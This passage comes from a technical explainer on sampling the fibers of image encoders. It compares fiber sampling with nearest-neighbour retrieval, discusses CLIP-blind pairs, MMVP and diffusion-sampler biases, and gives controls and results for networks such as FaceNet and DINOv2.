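Now suppose a sampler chooses the background 0.7 but paints the digit with the value 0.3 instead of 0.2. The pixel gets the colour 0.2 · 0.7 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.38, and the inverse returns (0.38 − 0.7) / −0.5 = 0.64 instead of 0.8. Every inked pixel in that channel comes out 20% too faint. This changes the compressed representation, so the wrong colour raises the fiber loss. The background can take any value without raising the loss, as long as the digit colour fits it.

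Rousselot and colleagues draw each background value from a mixture of three bell curves: 60% of the values are centred on 0.7 (standard deviation 0.08), 35% on 0.5 (0.015), and 5% on 0.1 (0.02). Because the digit's shape has no influence on the colours, the backgrounds on every fiber should follow this distribution. The third group is useful for checking whether a sampler covers rare cases. About 14% of images have a value from this group in at least one channel, and a sampler could omit all of them with little effect on its average loss.

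The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of each colour in the sampled and correct distributions, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far the sampled colours would have to shift to obtain the correct distribution. Errors with the same Wasserstein distance can have very different KL divergences. If a sampler shifts the narrow group around 0.5 by 0.05, the KL divergence for that group is about 5.6, while the same shift in the broad group around 0.7 gives only 0.2. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 in both cases.

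### The methods compared and the trade-off

The benchmark compares guidance with seven kinds of trained generator, some of them injective, meaning that they use fewer random numbers.

| Family | Full-dimensional models | Injective models |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible networks | normalizing flow | denoising normalizing flow, multilevel flow |
| Free-form flows, which approximate an invertible network with ordinary ones | free-form flow | free-form injective flow |
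| Models that generate images in many steps | diffusion, flow matching | none |

Rousselot and colleagues gave most of these generators 10 to 15 million parameters to keep the comparison fair. They had all of them produce the code of an autoencoder, as Rombach and colleagues had done, whereas the models that NDTM guides work directly on pixels. For every fiber, Rousselot and colleagues drew ten independent sets of samples from each trained generator and three with NDTM. They also varied the weight λ of the fiber loss in training and the strength γ of the guidance.

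Methods with a lower fiber loss generally had a higher KL divergence. One possible reason is that the correct digit value jumps from nearly 1 to nearly 0 when the background value passes 0.5. If a sampler paints a background of 0.51 with a digit value of 0.99, the background is only slightly wrong, but the inverse returns an ink value of −0.96 instead of 1. A generator heavily penalized for fiber loss could learn to avoid backgrounds near 0.5 altogether, which would lower its loss but make it miss about a third of the correct values in each channel.

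A single setting of λ and γ is therefore not enough to compare two methods. If one has a lower loss and the other a lower KL divergence, changing λ or γ might reverse the order. One method is clearly better only if it can match the other's loss at a lower divergence, or match the other's divergence at a lower loss.

As noted earlier, NDTM's weaker consistency with a prior of independent colours may be partly correct, because that prior changes the target distribution. With this benchmark's colours, the change could be large. Suppose the digit colours in the independent set were as common overall as in the original one. A background value c then appears on the fiber only if the fitting digit value turns up by chance, which is as likely as c itself. The correct density on the fiber is therefore proportional to the square of the original density. Squaring favours the tall, narrow peak:

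| Background group | Original share | Share after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Around 0.7 | 60% | 34% |
| Around 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| Around 0.1 | 5% | 1% |

A sampler that reproduced the original 60, 35 and 5% would be wrong for this prior.

The benchmark is much easier than photographs in one respect, because each fiber has only three dimensions and the samplers only have to get colours right. A method that fails on it is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but one that passes could still miss whole regions of a DINOv2 fiber.

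### Reporting the results

An average over queries can hide complete failures. For a chest X-ray classifier built on BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and their captions, Rousselot and colleagues report a fiber loss of 4.9 ± 9.9. The loss is a squared distance and can't be negative, so if 9.9 is a standard deviation, the losses can't be spread evenly around 4.9. For example, nine queries with a loss of 1.6 and one with a loss of 34.6 would give these figures. The samples for the nine queries would be close to their fibers, but those for the tenth would be farther from its fiber than the nearest real X-ray typically is (23.3). If 9.9 is the standard error of the mean, the individual losses vary even more. Their other X-ray classifier, a ConvNeXt network, had a loss of 1.2 ± 0.0, so the problem does not affect every encoder.

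A reader can judge a set of fiber samples if the analyst takes the following steps:

1. State which layer supplies the representation, and whether φ includes the resizing of the image and any scaling of the vector.
2. Save each sample as an ordinary image file, load it, and compute the loss from that file, because rounding the pixels can change the representation.
3. Divide the distance by the average distance between two unrelated images, and say whether the distances are squared.
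4. Compute the same measure for real images, such as the query's nearest neighbour in a dataset, other members of its class and altered copies of the query.
5. Use many queries, and report the median and the worst cases along with the mean. Exclude samples with a large loss before interpreting the rest.
6. Report fidelity and consistency for the same samples, at several strengths of guidance or weights of the fiber loss. Include how much the samples from a single query differ from one another, to catch a sampler that merely copies the query.

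## Comparing samples with nearest neighbours from a dataset

Before generating anything, one can look for real images whose representations are close to that of the query. This procedure, called retrieval, takes five steps:

1. Choose a dataset, encode every image in it at the layer under study, and store the representations.
2. Encode the query image.
3. Compute the distance between the query's representation and each stored one.
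4. Sort the dataset by this distance, and remove the query itself and any copies of it.
5. Look at the closest images and note how they differ from the query.

The nearest neighbour of a spaniel on grass can be a spaniel on sand whether the encoder ignores the ground or records it perfectly. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, one for the breed and one for the ground (0 for grass, 1 for sand), and represents the spaniel on grass as (7, 0). The dataset contains a spaniel on sand, (7, 1), and a terrier on grass, (4, 0). The spaniel on sand is the nearest neighbour, at a distance of 1, and the ground accounts for all of that distance. A good fiber sampler would return only spaniels on grass.

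How much retrieval reveals about an invariance therefore depends on how close the neighbours are.

### Why a dataset rarely contains two images from one fiber

Rousselot and colleagues point out that one generally can't rely on a dataset to contain several images from any single fiber. Near matches are possible, but they become rare very quickly as d, the number of independent ways in which representations vary, increases.

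If N representations with d dimensions are spread evenly over a range of width R in each dimension, the typical gap between neighbours is about R / N^(1/d). The grey converter outputs a single number between 0 and 255, so the outputs for a thousand colours are about 0.26 apart, and almost any query has a very close match. With two such numbers the gap grows to about 8, and with ten it grows to about 128, which is half the width of the range.

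Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour therefore takes 2^d times as many images, which is four times as many for d = 2 and about a million times for d = 20. Collecting enough photographs soon becomes impractical, but a sampler can keep adjusting a single image to reduce the distance.

In practice, representations of common subjects lie close together and those of unusual subjects are isolated, so retrieval works worst for unusual queries, which are often the most interesting for a safety check.

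### Seven comparisons

Rousselot and colleagues report the average fiber loss, a squared distance, for seven combinations of encoder and dataset. Cue-conflict images show objects in the texture of something else, and CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays. Qwen is the vision encoder of Qwen-2B, a model that answers questions about images. The last two columns give the ratio of the samples' distance to the neighbour's, which is the square root of the ratio of their losses.

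| Encoder and dataset | Samples | Nearest neighbour | Augmented query | Ratio of losses | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 273 ± 4 | 1,225 | 440 | 22% | 47% |
| Inception, ImageNet | 34.8 ± 0.7 | 123.9 | 94.9 | 28% | 53% |
| DINOv2, cue-conflict | 487 ± 3 | 1,069 | 946 | 46% | 67% |
| ResNet-50, cue-conflict | 38.1 ± 0.7 | 74.9 | 101.3 | 51% | 71% |
| BiomedCLIP, CheXpert | 4.9 ± 9.9 | 23.3 | – | 21% | 46% |
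| ConvNeXt, CheXpert | 1.2 ± 0.0 | 10.9 | – | 11% | 33% |
| Qwen, CheXpert | 5.5 | 17.8 | – | 31% | 56% |

The square root matters. For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the neighbour's loss is 4.5 times the samples' loss, but the neighbour is only about 2.1 times as far away. (Strictly, the square root of an average loss is a root-mean-square distance, which is slightly larger than the average distance if the distances vary.)

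In every row, the samples are on average closer to the query than any retrieved image, but they are not on the fiber. Their distance from the query is still between a third and almost three quarters of the nearest neighbour's, and a feature that differs between a sample and the query could account for part of that distance.

Matching the DINOv2 samples by retrieval would require a dataset 2.1^d times as large, or about 43 times for d = 5, 1,800 times for d = 10 and 3.3 million times for d = 20. Nobody knows the right d for DINOv2, but even d = 10 would make the comparison impractical for most datasets.

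The cue-conflict rows have the highest ratios. For DINOv2, the samples are farther from the query than they are on ImageNet, while the neighbours are slightly closer. The samples are likely worse in part because the diffusion prior learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it may produce few images with the representation of, say, a cat made of elephant skin.

The neighbours' losses for BiomedCLIP and ConvNeXt, 23.3 and 10.9, are surprisingly large for a representation of just five logits. If 100,000 X-rays were spread evenly over a five-dimensional box with sides of 10 logits, the nearest neighbour would typically be about 0.7 away, a loss of about 0.5. Perhaps the search covered few X-rays, the logits are spread much more widely, or a few unusual queries raised the average. Rousselot and colleagues don't state how many images they searched. A larger search might close much of the gap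 in these two rows, so they are weaker evidence for sampling than the ImageNet rows.

### An altered copy of the query as a third reference

The "augmented query" in the table is a copy of the query after random changes such as cropping or shifting the colours. Rousselot and colleagues used the changes from DINOv2's training, which teaches the network to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same image. The copy's loss shows how far the representation moves when the picture's content stays roughly the same.

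For DINOv2 on ImageNet, the altered copy is at 60% of the neighbour's distance from the query, and the samples are at 47%. The samples are therefore closer to the query than a copy altered in ways that DINOv2 was trained to tolerate. Bordes and colleagues found the same order with their trained generator. For one query each in the representation spaces of DINO and SimCLR, the generated images were closer to the query than copies altered by a flip, a crop, a colour change, or the full random mixture used to train DINO and SwAV.

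In the ResNet-50 row, by contrast, altering a cue-conflict picture gave a loss of 101.3, while replacing it with the nearest other picture gave 74.9, so the altered copy was 16% farther away than a different image. This may be because this ResNet-50 was never trained to ignore the particular set of changes that DINOv2 was trained to ignore. The neighbour may also have had the same texture as the query. Rousselot and colleagues found that this network represents structure more locally than DINOv2 does, so a matching texture could count for more than an unaltered layout.

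An altered copy is therefore a fair reference only if the changes suit the encoder. Severe cropping can remove the main object, and the loss should then be large. Applying one kind of change at a time is more informative. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* does this with nine kinds, including noise, blur, flips and changes of perspective.

### The case for real images

If a retrieved photograph and a sample have the same loss, the photograph is stronger evidence that the encoder confuses two kinds of content. The sample's loss may be low partly because of pixel changes that no person would notice, whereas a photograph taken without reference to the encoder can contain such patterns only by accident. A sample with a lower loss than a photograph is therefore not necessarily better evidence.

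Retrieval also shows confusions that can happen in practice, because the query and its neighbour both came from a camera or a scanner. Their similarities can't be due to a generator's biases, though they may reflect biases in the dataset. For example, if all the cows in the dataset stand on grass, the neighbours of a cow will too. Many datasets also come with labels, so a program can list the queries whose nearest neighbour has a different label, such as a different diagnosis.

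Retrieval also takes little compute. With 100 denoising steps and five gradient steps at each, guidance runs the encoder 500 times per sample, or 50,000 times for 100 samples. The same number of runs would encode all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, and one can then reuse the stored representations for every query. Guidance needs further compute for the diffusion model and the gradients. Retrieval needs no gradients, so it works even if the owner of an encoder provides only its outputs.

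Retrieved images can also be used to build a benchmark. A person can look at two photographs, write a question that has a different answer for each, and ask any model that question about both.

### CLIP-blind pairs

Finding two close images somewhere in a dataset is much easier than finding a close neighbour for one particular query. A dataset of N images contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many images give about a hundred times as many pairs. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) used this fact on text, searching for captions that CLIP represents alike although they describe different images. It found 2,131,440 such pairs among 616,767 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. That is about one in every 89,000 possible pairs.

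In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of pictures from the web. They encoded each image with both CLIP and DINOv2, and kept the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these CLIP-blind pairs. They used DINOv2 in place of human judgement of whether two images look different, because there are too many pairs to check by eye.

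Tong and colleagues built a benchmark called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) from these pairs. For each pair, they inspected the images to find a difference that CLIP had apparently missed and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The benchmark has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images of a pair, so guessing gives 25%.

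People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the models that Tong and colleagues tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. The questions fell into nine groups, including direction, counting, viewpoint and text in the image. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that use CLIP as their vision encoder, tended to fail on the same groups as CLIP (a correlation above 0.7 for each).

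Larger CLIP-style encoders did not solve the problem. Tong and colleagues made a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, in which an encoder must match two images with two short descriptions. The original CLIP got 19.3% of the pairs right, and the best newer encoder got 39.3%. An encoder with five billion parameters, about twelve times as many as CLIP, got 33.3%. More data and parameters clearly helped with only two of the nine groups, colour and the state of an object.

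These results are from 2024, and MMVP scores for models released in 2026 are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which also tests multimodal models on their weak points but does not use Tong and colleagues' pairs. Across its three broad task areas, GPT-5 scored between 42% and 71%, the later GPT-5.5 between 56% and 85%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 66% and 84%. Models have therefore improved on tasks of this general kind, but one can't convert these figures into MMVP scores.

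### What a blind pair reveals about the encoder

A failure on MMVP does not show that the encoder lost the information. Li, Koh and Du (2024) tested this in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, using three language models that all receive images from the same CLIP encoder with fixed weights. They turned the MMVP questions into a matching task and counted a pair as correct only if both matches were right.

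| Model | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 14.0% |
| Phi-3-V | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.0% |
| LLaMA-3-V | 50.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |

All three language models did better than CLIP, so the encoder must have kept some information that CLIP's own comparison doesn't use. CLIP compares images and captions using one summary vector for the whole image, while the language models receive 576 vectors, one for each patch.

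Li and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector. On pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another, the share of correct pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. Two images can therefore have nearly the same summary vector while their patch vectors differ in a way that a language model can use. Anyone sampling fibers to explain a language model's mistakes should hold the patch vectors fixed, since those are the model's input.

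The images in a blind pair don't share a fiber even for the summary vector. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, or a distance of 0.32 between vectors of length 1. A difference that large could easily include a small component along the dog's direction.

### Whether to trust CLIP's image similarities

The two thresholds are also hard to compare, because similarities in different encoders are not on a common scale. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, computed the similarity of the same pairs of COCO photographs with several encoders. Two sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, typically differed by about 0.07. DINOv3 and CLIP differed by about 0.55, which is more than the 0.35 between Tong and colleagues' thresholds. A gap of that size may therefore be quite ordinary. (The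 figure covers all kinds of pairs, and the gap could be smaller for the very similar ones that the search selects.)

A low similarity in a DINO model doesn't always mean that CLIP made a mistake, either. In one of Gideoni and colleagues' examples, two photographs show a small bird on a branch. Their captions have a similarity of 0.97, but the photographs have a similarity of −0.06 in DINOv3. It would be reasonable for an encoder trained on captions to treat the two as alike. Selecting pairs by rank would avoid the problem of scale. For example, one could take the closest 0.1% of pairs in CLIP and keep those in the more distant half in DINOv2. A person would still have to decide whether the difference between the images in each pair matters.

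A more basic worry is that CLIP's training compares images only with texts, never with other images, so the distances between images might be arbitrary. Herzog and Wang, in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, argue that they are not. If an image vector x has d numbers, and T is a table whose rows are the vectors of d captions, then the similarities s between the image and the captions satisfy

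T x = s, so x = T⁻¹ s.

An image's similarities to enough captions thus determine its vector, and with it the image's similarity to every other image. Herzog and Wang write that T can be inverted because the captions are all different, but the caption vectors must also span the space. For example, three different vectors that lie in one plane cannot determine a point in three-dimensional space. A large training set should contain enough independent captions, so the conclusion probably holds. But it means only that the image similarities follow from the text similarities, and these may not reflect every difference a person would care about.

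Herzog and Wang's experiments support the use of CLIP-style encoders for finding images of the same category. In one test, they classified images by similarity to the average of 16 labelled examples per class, without using any text. Across 11 datasets, SigLIP, trained only on images with captions, averaged 82.5% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for DINOv2 and 73.5% for CLIP. On a simple set of cat and dog photographs, CLIP was better than DINOv2 and DINOv3 at retrieving images of the same animal. Herzog and Wang therefore see no sign that training on captions alone spoils image similarities, though they say their experiments don't strictly rule this out.

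The results depend on what counts as similar. Restricting CLIP's vectors to the directions that best separate class names improved retrieval on the category datasets, raising one CLIP model's average score from 53.7 to 61.3. But it made the model slightly worse at finding street scenes with the same weather or time of day. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a lemon and a tennis ball, which may be hard to tell apart by image similarity because both are round and yellow.

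These findings are compatible with the existence of blind pairs, because an encoder can group dogs with dogs very well even if its embedding barely changes with the direction a dog faces. A high CLIP similarity is therefore decent evidence that two images show the same kind of thing, but poor evidence that they match in direction, number or position.

### Choosing a method and combining the two

Retrieval is the better starting point for finding which real images an encoder will confuse, as in a search engine or a program that removes duplicates. It is also sufficient when the representation has only a few independent numbers, since a large dataset will then contain very close neighbours. Sampling is worth the extra effort for studying one particular image, especially an unusual one with no close neighbours, or a combination of features that the dataset lacks.

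The methods also work well together. An analyst can search a dataset for blind pairs and then sample the fiber of one image from each pair. Suppose the two photographs differ in the direction a dog faces. If the samples show dogs facing both ways, and are much closer to the query than the other photograph is, the encoder probably keeps little information about direction. If the dog in every sample faces the same way as in the query, direction may well account for some of the distance between the two photographs.

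When a feature varies unexpectedly among the samples, the analyst can also search the dataset for pairs of real images that differ mainly in that feature. If their embeddings are close together compared with those of pairs that differ in something the encoder clearly keeps, this would support the finding without relying on a generator.

Bordes and colleagues used nearest neighbours to choose which part of a representation to change. They took a photograph of a dog in clothes and found its neighbours under SimCLR, nearly all of which were dogs without clothes. They then set to zero the numbers in the photograph's representation that were most often non-zero among the neighbours, and generated images from what was left. The images showed a variety of clothes but no dog.

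## Reading a set of samples without mistaking the generator for the encoder

Researchers, including Bordes and colleagues, usually assume that whatever stays constant across fiber samples is encoded and whatever varies is not. Either assumption can be wrong, because the samples depend on the image prior and the sampling method as well as on the encoder.

### A feature can stay constant without being encoded

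Suppose an encoder records only which animal is in a photograph, and the image prior contains cows only on grass. Every sample from the fiber of a cow photograph will then show grass. By the rule, we would conclude that the encoder records grass, but the grass comes from the prior. If the prior also contained cows on beaches, some samples from the same fiber would show beaches.

Researchers who reconstruct images from brain scans have had a similar problem. Their software translates a scan into image features, from which a diffusion model draws a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested one such method after shuffling the values at each point of the brain across the test images, which destroyed any link between a scan and the picture the person had seen. They generated five images per scan and kept the one most similar to the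 real picture, as the method's developers had done. The results still looked convincing. *BrainBits* (2024) also attributes many of the details in such reconstructions to the diffusion model, and reports that random images from the model's prior score far higher than most people would expect.

One advantage of fiber sampling is that an analyst can encode every finished sample and measure its fiber loss, which exposes images unrelated to the query. But the loss doesn't help with the cows, because all those samples are on the fiber.

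The right comparison for guided samples of a cow is with the prior's own pictures of cows. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes how a reconstruction with little signal falls back on a typical image of the inferred class, so grass in every guided sample may come from the prior. Unguided images from the whole prior would show kitchens and deserts as well as meadows, and comparing the samples with those would make the grass look like a finding about the encoder.

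Small sets of samples can also mislead. If a dog faces left in half the realistic images on a fiber and right in the other half, three random samples will all show it facing the same way a quarter of the time.

### Samplers that miss part of the fiber

Even if the prior contains the alternative, the sampler may rarely produce it. Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026, *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*) tested DPS, the older guidance method that NDTM outperformed on blurred photographs. They used points in a plane instead of images so they could calculate the right answer, and they gave the sampler the exact score. DPS put about 99% of its samples in one of two clusters, when a correct sampler would have divided them about equally.

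This happens because DPS in effect treats the measurement as more precise than it is, which favours the cluster nearer to the target. If the two clusters were dogs facing left and dogs facing right, all ten samples would face the same way about 90% of the time, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the encoder records direction.

*A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) compared three samplers on four tasks with known answers, and none produced calibrated samples, whose spread matches the real uncertainty. In *Coupled Data and Measurement Space Dynamics for Enhanced Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2025), DPS and a method called ReSample either missed some of the clusters in an artificial dataset or got their overall shape wrong. *What does guidance do?* (2024) also finds that the variety of samples falls towards zero as guidance gets stronger.

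None of these tests used NDTM. Like DPS, it approximates the loss by computing it at the expected clean image, but it chooses its corrections differently. The 99% figure therefore doesn't apply to NDTM, though the same kind of error may occur.

Pandey and colleagues justify NDTM's approximations with its good results on image repair. Those results are weak evidence here, because image repair requires only one plausible image, whereas a fiber study requires samples that include the different kinds of image in roughly the right proportions.

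There are also several proposals for correcting the bias:

- Porteous and colleagues derive a weight for each DPS sample that would make the weighted set exact. In their example, though, 1,000 samples would include only about ten from the neglected cluster, and those ten would have to carry half the total weight.
- *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) considers many possible clean images at each step instead of only their average.
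- *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) adds a correction that needs no training. It makes sampling slower, and the paper warns that it may be less stable or effective in high dimensions, which is where fiber sampling takes place.

In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) test a sampler by replacing the prior with a finite set of training images, which lets them compute the correct distribution and compare it with the sampler's. This diagnostic works for any encoder in principle, but it is likely to be most useful for small representations. With a 2,048-number representation, the image nearest to the target would probably receive almost all the weight.

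### A feature can vary and still be encoded

A feature that the encoder records may still vary across the samples because some fiber loss remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst samples the fibers of a photograph of a red car for two encoders. For both, the samples have an average loss of 270 and show cars in several colours. The analyst then changes only the car's colour in the query to blue and measures the loss between the original and the edited copy.

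| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of the samples | 270 | 270 |
| Colour of the car in the samples | varies | varies |
| Loss from changing only the colour | 150 | 2 |

Encoder A clearly responds to the colour of the car. Its samples can still show blue cars because the colour change adds 150 to the loss, well below the samples' total of 270. For encoder B, the colour change accounts for less than 1% of the remaining loss, so only B's result supports invariance to colour.

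Even for B, the samples support the claim that the encoder discards colour but do not prove it. If changing red to blue always shifts the representation slightly in the same direction, and few other changes do, a later program could learn to predict the colour from that shift. The analyst can check by training a small classifier to predict colour from the representation. If it succeeds on new images, B encodes colour weakly.

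An edit can also produce a large loss even when the edited value can't be recovered from the encoder's output. In the grey converter, raising the red value of (100, 100, 100) to 200 changes the brightness by 29.9, a loss of about 894. Yet the pink (200, 50, 95) has almost the same brightness as the original grey, because its lower green and blue values offset the extra red. Direct edits test one change at a time, while samplers can also find combinations of changes that cancel out.

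Sometimes a feature varies across samples because the generator can't draw it as it appears in the query. Bordes and colleagues saw this with segmentation masks, which are street scenes redrawn as flat areas of colour, one for each kind of object. They encoded the masks with a DINO network trained on ImageNet, and a generator also trained on ImageNet reproduced them badly. When they trained a second generator on masks and left DINO unchanged, the samples matched the originals almost perfectly, which showed that the earlier errors came from the first generator and not from information lost in DINO.

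A faulty sampler can also produce false variation. Burns and Fridovich-Keil found that popular methods sometimes return images that are plausible under the prior but inconsistent with the measurement, even when the measurement is linear and the correct samples form a single cluster. Measuring the loss of every sample will catch most of these images, but it can't reveal kinds of images that the sampler never produces.

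### Choosing the prior is part of the question

Because p(x|h) keeps the relative probabilities of the prior, the question "What does this encoder ignore?" is incomplete unless it specifies the images of interest, as in "Which differences between ordinary chest X-rays does this encoder ignore?"

The choice of prior matters a lot when a feature is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one X-ray in 10,000 shows a dangerous finding, and that an encoder ignores the finding completely. If the prior matches ordinary patients, there is only about a 1% chance that any of 100 fiber samples will show it. If half the images in the prior show the finding, about 50 of the samples should. So 100 samples without the finding are almost no evidence under the first prior, but under the second they are strong evidence that the encoder records the finding, as long as the sampler works properly.

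This is the case for the deliberately high-risk prior that Rousselot and colleagues suggest for safety checks. It reveals whether the encoder can confuse dangerous cases with harmless ones. It doesn't directly tell us how often that would happen in a hospital, but one can work this out from

odds in the samples = odds in the prior × p(h | finding) / p(h | no finding).

The last fraction compares how often X-rays with and without the finding receive the representation h. If 20% of the samples from the high-risk prior show the finding, the odds are 1 to 4. The prior odds were 1 to 1, so the fraction is 1/4, and the representation carries some information about the finding. Among ordinary patients, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so about one in 40,000 images on this fiber would show the finding. The calculation assumes that the two priors differ only in how common the finding is. It also assumes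 that the sampler gets the proportions right, so an error like the one in DPS would invalidate it.

Leaving out the prior is still a choice that can affect which images a search finds. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) ran three kinds of search for images with nearly the same representation as a target photograph: one with no penalty, one that favoured natural-looking images, and one that rewarded images for looking different from the target. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the first two gave images that resembled the target, while the third gave images that looked nothing like it. Whether the network seemed to share human invariances therefore depended on the search.

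For comparing networks, Nanda and colleagues recommend the search without a penalty, because the other two can make all networks look good or all look bad. That is sensible, but the search still favours images near its starting point. The search that rewards difference is better for finding out whether any badly mismatched image exists. Finding out which realistic images an encoder confuses requires a realistic prior.

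### A checklist of controls

An analyst can rule out most of these mistakes as follows:

1. **Sample the prior without guidance.** Count how often the feature appears, both overall and among images of the same kind as the query. If it is just as common there as in the fiber samples, its constancy is no evidence that the encoder records it.
2. **Edit the feature directly and measure the loss.** Make the edit about as large as the variation in the samples, and compare its loss with theirs. It also helps to sample the fiber of the edited image. If a generator that receives only h returns coloured images for a photograph and grey ones for its grey copy, h must contain information about colour.
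3. **Vary the prior.** Use a second generator trained on different images, including some that show the alternative. A finding about the encoder should survive the change, provided that both priors contain the alternative.
4. **Use many query images.** Include queries with and without the feature. If the samples show a common version of the feature whichever version the query has, the prior may be supplying it.
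5. **Show random samples.** Decide in advance how many to generate, then show all of them or a random subset. The shuffled brain scans show how misleading it can be to pick the best of just five. If a figure shows selected samples, say how they were selected and how many were rejected.
6. **Have people or several networks judge the changes.** A network used as a judge has invariances of its own and may miss the very change under study.

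Rousselot and colleagues give an example of a judge that shares the encoder's invariances. They sampled the fibers of one version of the Inception network and computed the FID with that same version, which gave an excellent score of 3.8. With a slightly different version of Inception, the FID of samples from the same fibers was 33.5. They also found that two classifiers with the same architecture and training tend to share fibers, so a second network built and trained like the encoder would be a poor judge. A network with a different architecture and training data is a better choice.

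People's judgments of how similar two images look can also differ from a network's measurements. Nanda and colleagues asked people whether a generated image looked more like the target photograph or the noise from which the search had started. They made the same comparison with LPIPS, a common network-based measure of perceptual similarity.

| Network that supplied the representation | People chose the photograph | LPIPS chose the photograph |
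|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 54% |

LPIPS ranked the two networks correctly, so it is useful for comparisons too large for human judges. But relying on it alone would be misleading, because it scored nearly half the images from the adversarially trained network as closer to noise than to the photograph, and people almost never judged them that way.

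### Encoded, used and acted on

Suppose a system that answers questions about images can't tell which way a dog is facing. The representation may lack the direction, or it may contain the direction but a later layer doesn't use it. Each explanation needs its own evidence beyond the system's failure.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The representation lacks the feature | The feature varies across fiber samples, a direct edit barely changes the representation, and a classifier trained on representations can't predict the feature |
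| A later layer does not use the feature | The feature stays constant in fibers of the earlier layer, after the controls above, but varies in fibers of the later one |
| The whole system fails on the feature | The system gives wrong answers for pairs of images that differ in the feature |

An invented classifier shows how one of the first two claims can be true without the other. Its representation has one number for shape and one for texture, and its final layer computes 0 × shape + 3 × texture. The representation fully encodes shape, but shape has no effect on the score. Rousselot and colleagues think something like this happens to shape information in a ResNet-50.

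The remedy depends on which claim is true. Retraining a later layer may be enough if that layer doesn't use the feature, but if the representation lacks the feature, the system needs a different encoder or another source of information about the image. Rousselot and colleagues therefore sampled the vision encoder's fibers when a language model gave wrong answers about X-rays with the heart on the right. They conclude only that the encoder records the heart's position weakly or not at all.

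Whether the encoder represents a dog's direction weakly or not at all matters because a later layer can amplify a small difference. A weight of 50, for example, turns a difference of 0.1 into one of 5. The analyst should also run the whole system on the fiber samples. If it correctly distinguishes left-facing dogs from right-facing ones, the representation did contain the direction.

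## What samples have shown about encoders of natural images

### What a face recogniser loses with depth

FaceNet is a face-recognition network that turns each photograph into a vector. Two photographs of the same person should get similar vectors. In 2020, Rombach and colleagues used it to find out where a network loses information. At each of several layers, they drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs and measured how much the decoded images varied.

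The variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, which suggests that FaceNet discards most information in its deepest layers. Samples from deeper layers also varied more in head pose, which a face recogniser should discard because it doesn't affect a person's identity.

Glasses did not vary in this way. They were still visible, even at the last layer, when Rombach and colleagues averaged the samples for a person wearing them. The image prior probably doesn't explain this, since most of the celebrity photographs used to train the generator show no glasses.

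A second experiment supports this. Rombach and colleagues edited one attribute of a face at a time (hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age or smile) and measured how far FaceNet's final vector moved. The vector was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. The edits were not perfectly isolated, because changing the gender also changed the length of the hair. They infer that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who have just put on glasses. This is plausible, but a direct test would compare photographs of the same people with and without glasses. FaceNet is also an older network, and current face recognisers may behave differently.

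FaceNet also keeps information that its task does not require. Rombach and colleagues trained a new generator on animal faces and left FaceNet unchanged. Samples from most layers roughly preserved the animal's appearance, and some resemblance remained even at the last layer.

### How invariances develop during training

Rombach and colleagues also followed a small classifier, SqueezeNet, as it learned to recognise coloured digits. The digit and background colours were random, so they were useless for the task. At 20 points during training, they estimated how much of the variation in each feature the representation accounted for.

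| Feature | After 4,000 steps | After 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.6% | 36.1% |
| Background colour | 38.4% | 2.8% |

Before training, the representation mostly contained the background colour, which fills most of the pixels. After training, the network discarded most of the colour by the layer under study, although it could have kept it and ignored it in the final layer.

Bordes and colleagues saw something similar early in the training of a self-supervised network. After one pass through the training images, samples for a photograph of a parrot showed vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, the shapes were more accurate.

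What the network learns next depends on the task. Many self-supervised methods train a network to give similar vectors to two copies of the same photograph, usually altered by both cropping and colour changes. When Bordes and colleagues used only cropping, a simple classifier trained on the resulting representations was 95% accurate on the training images but only about 20% accurate on new ones. The samples for a photograph of a guitar had the right colours but nothing like a guitar's shape. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so the network could match them without learning about shape, which may explain the classifier's poor accuracy on new images.

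### Backbones keep what projectors discard

In 2021, Bordes and colleagues found that when a network is trained to match altered copies of a photograph, the output of its backbone, which is the part people use, still largely reflects the alterations. The training objective applies only to the output of the projector on top of the backbone.

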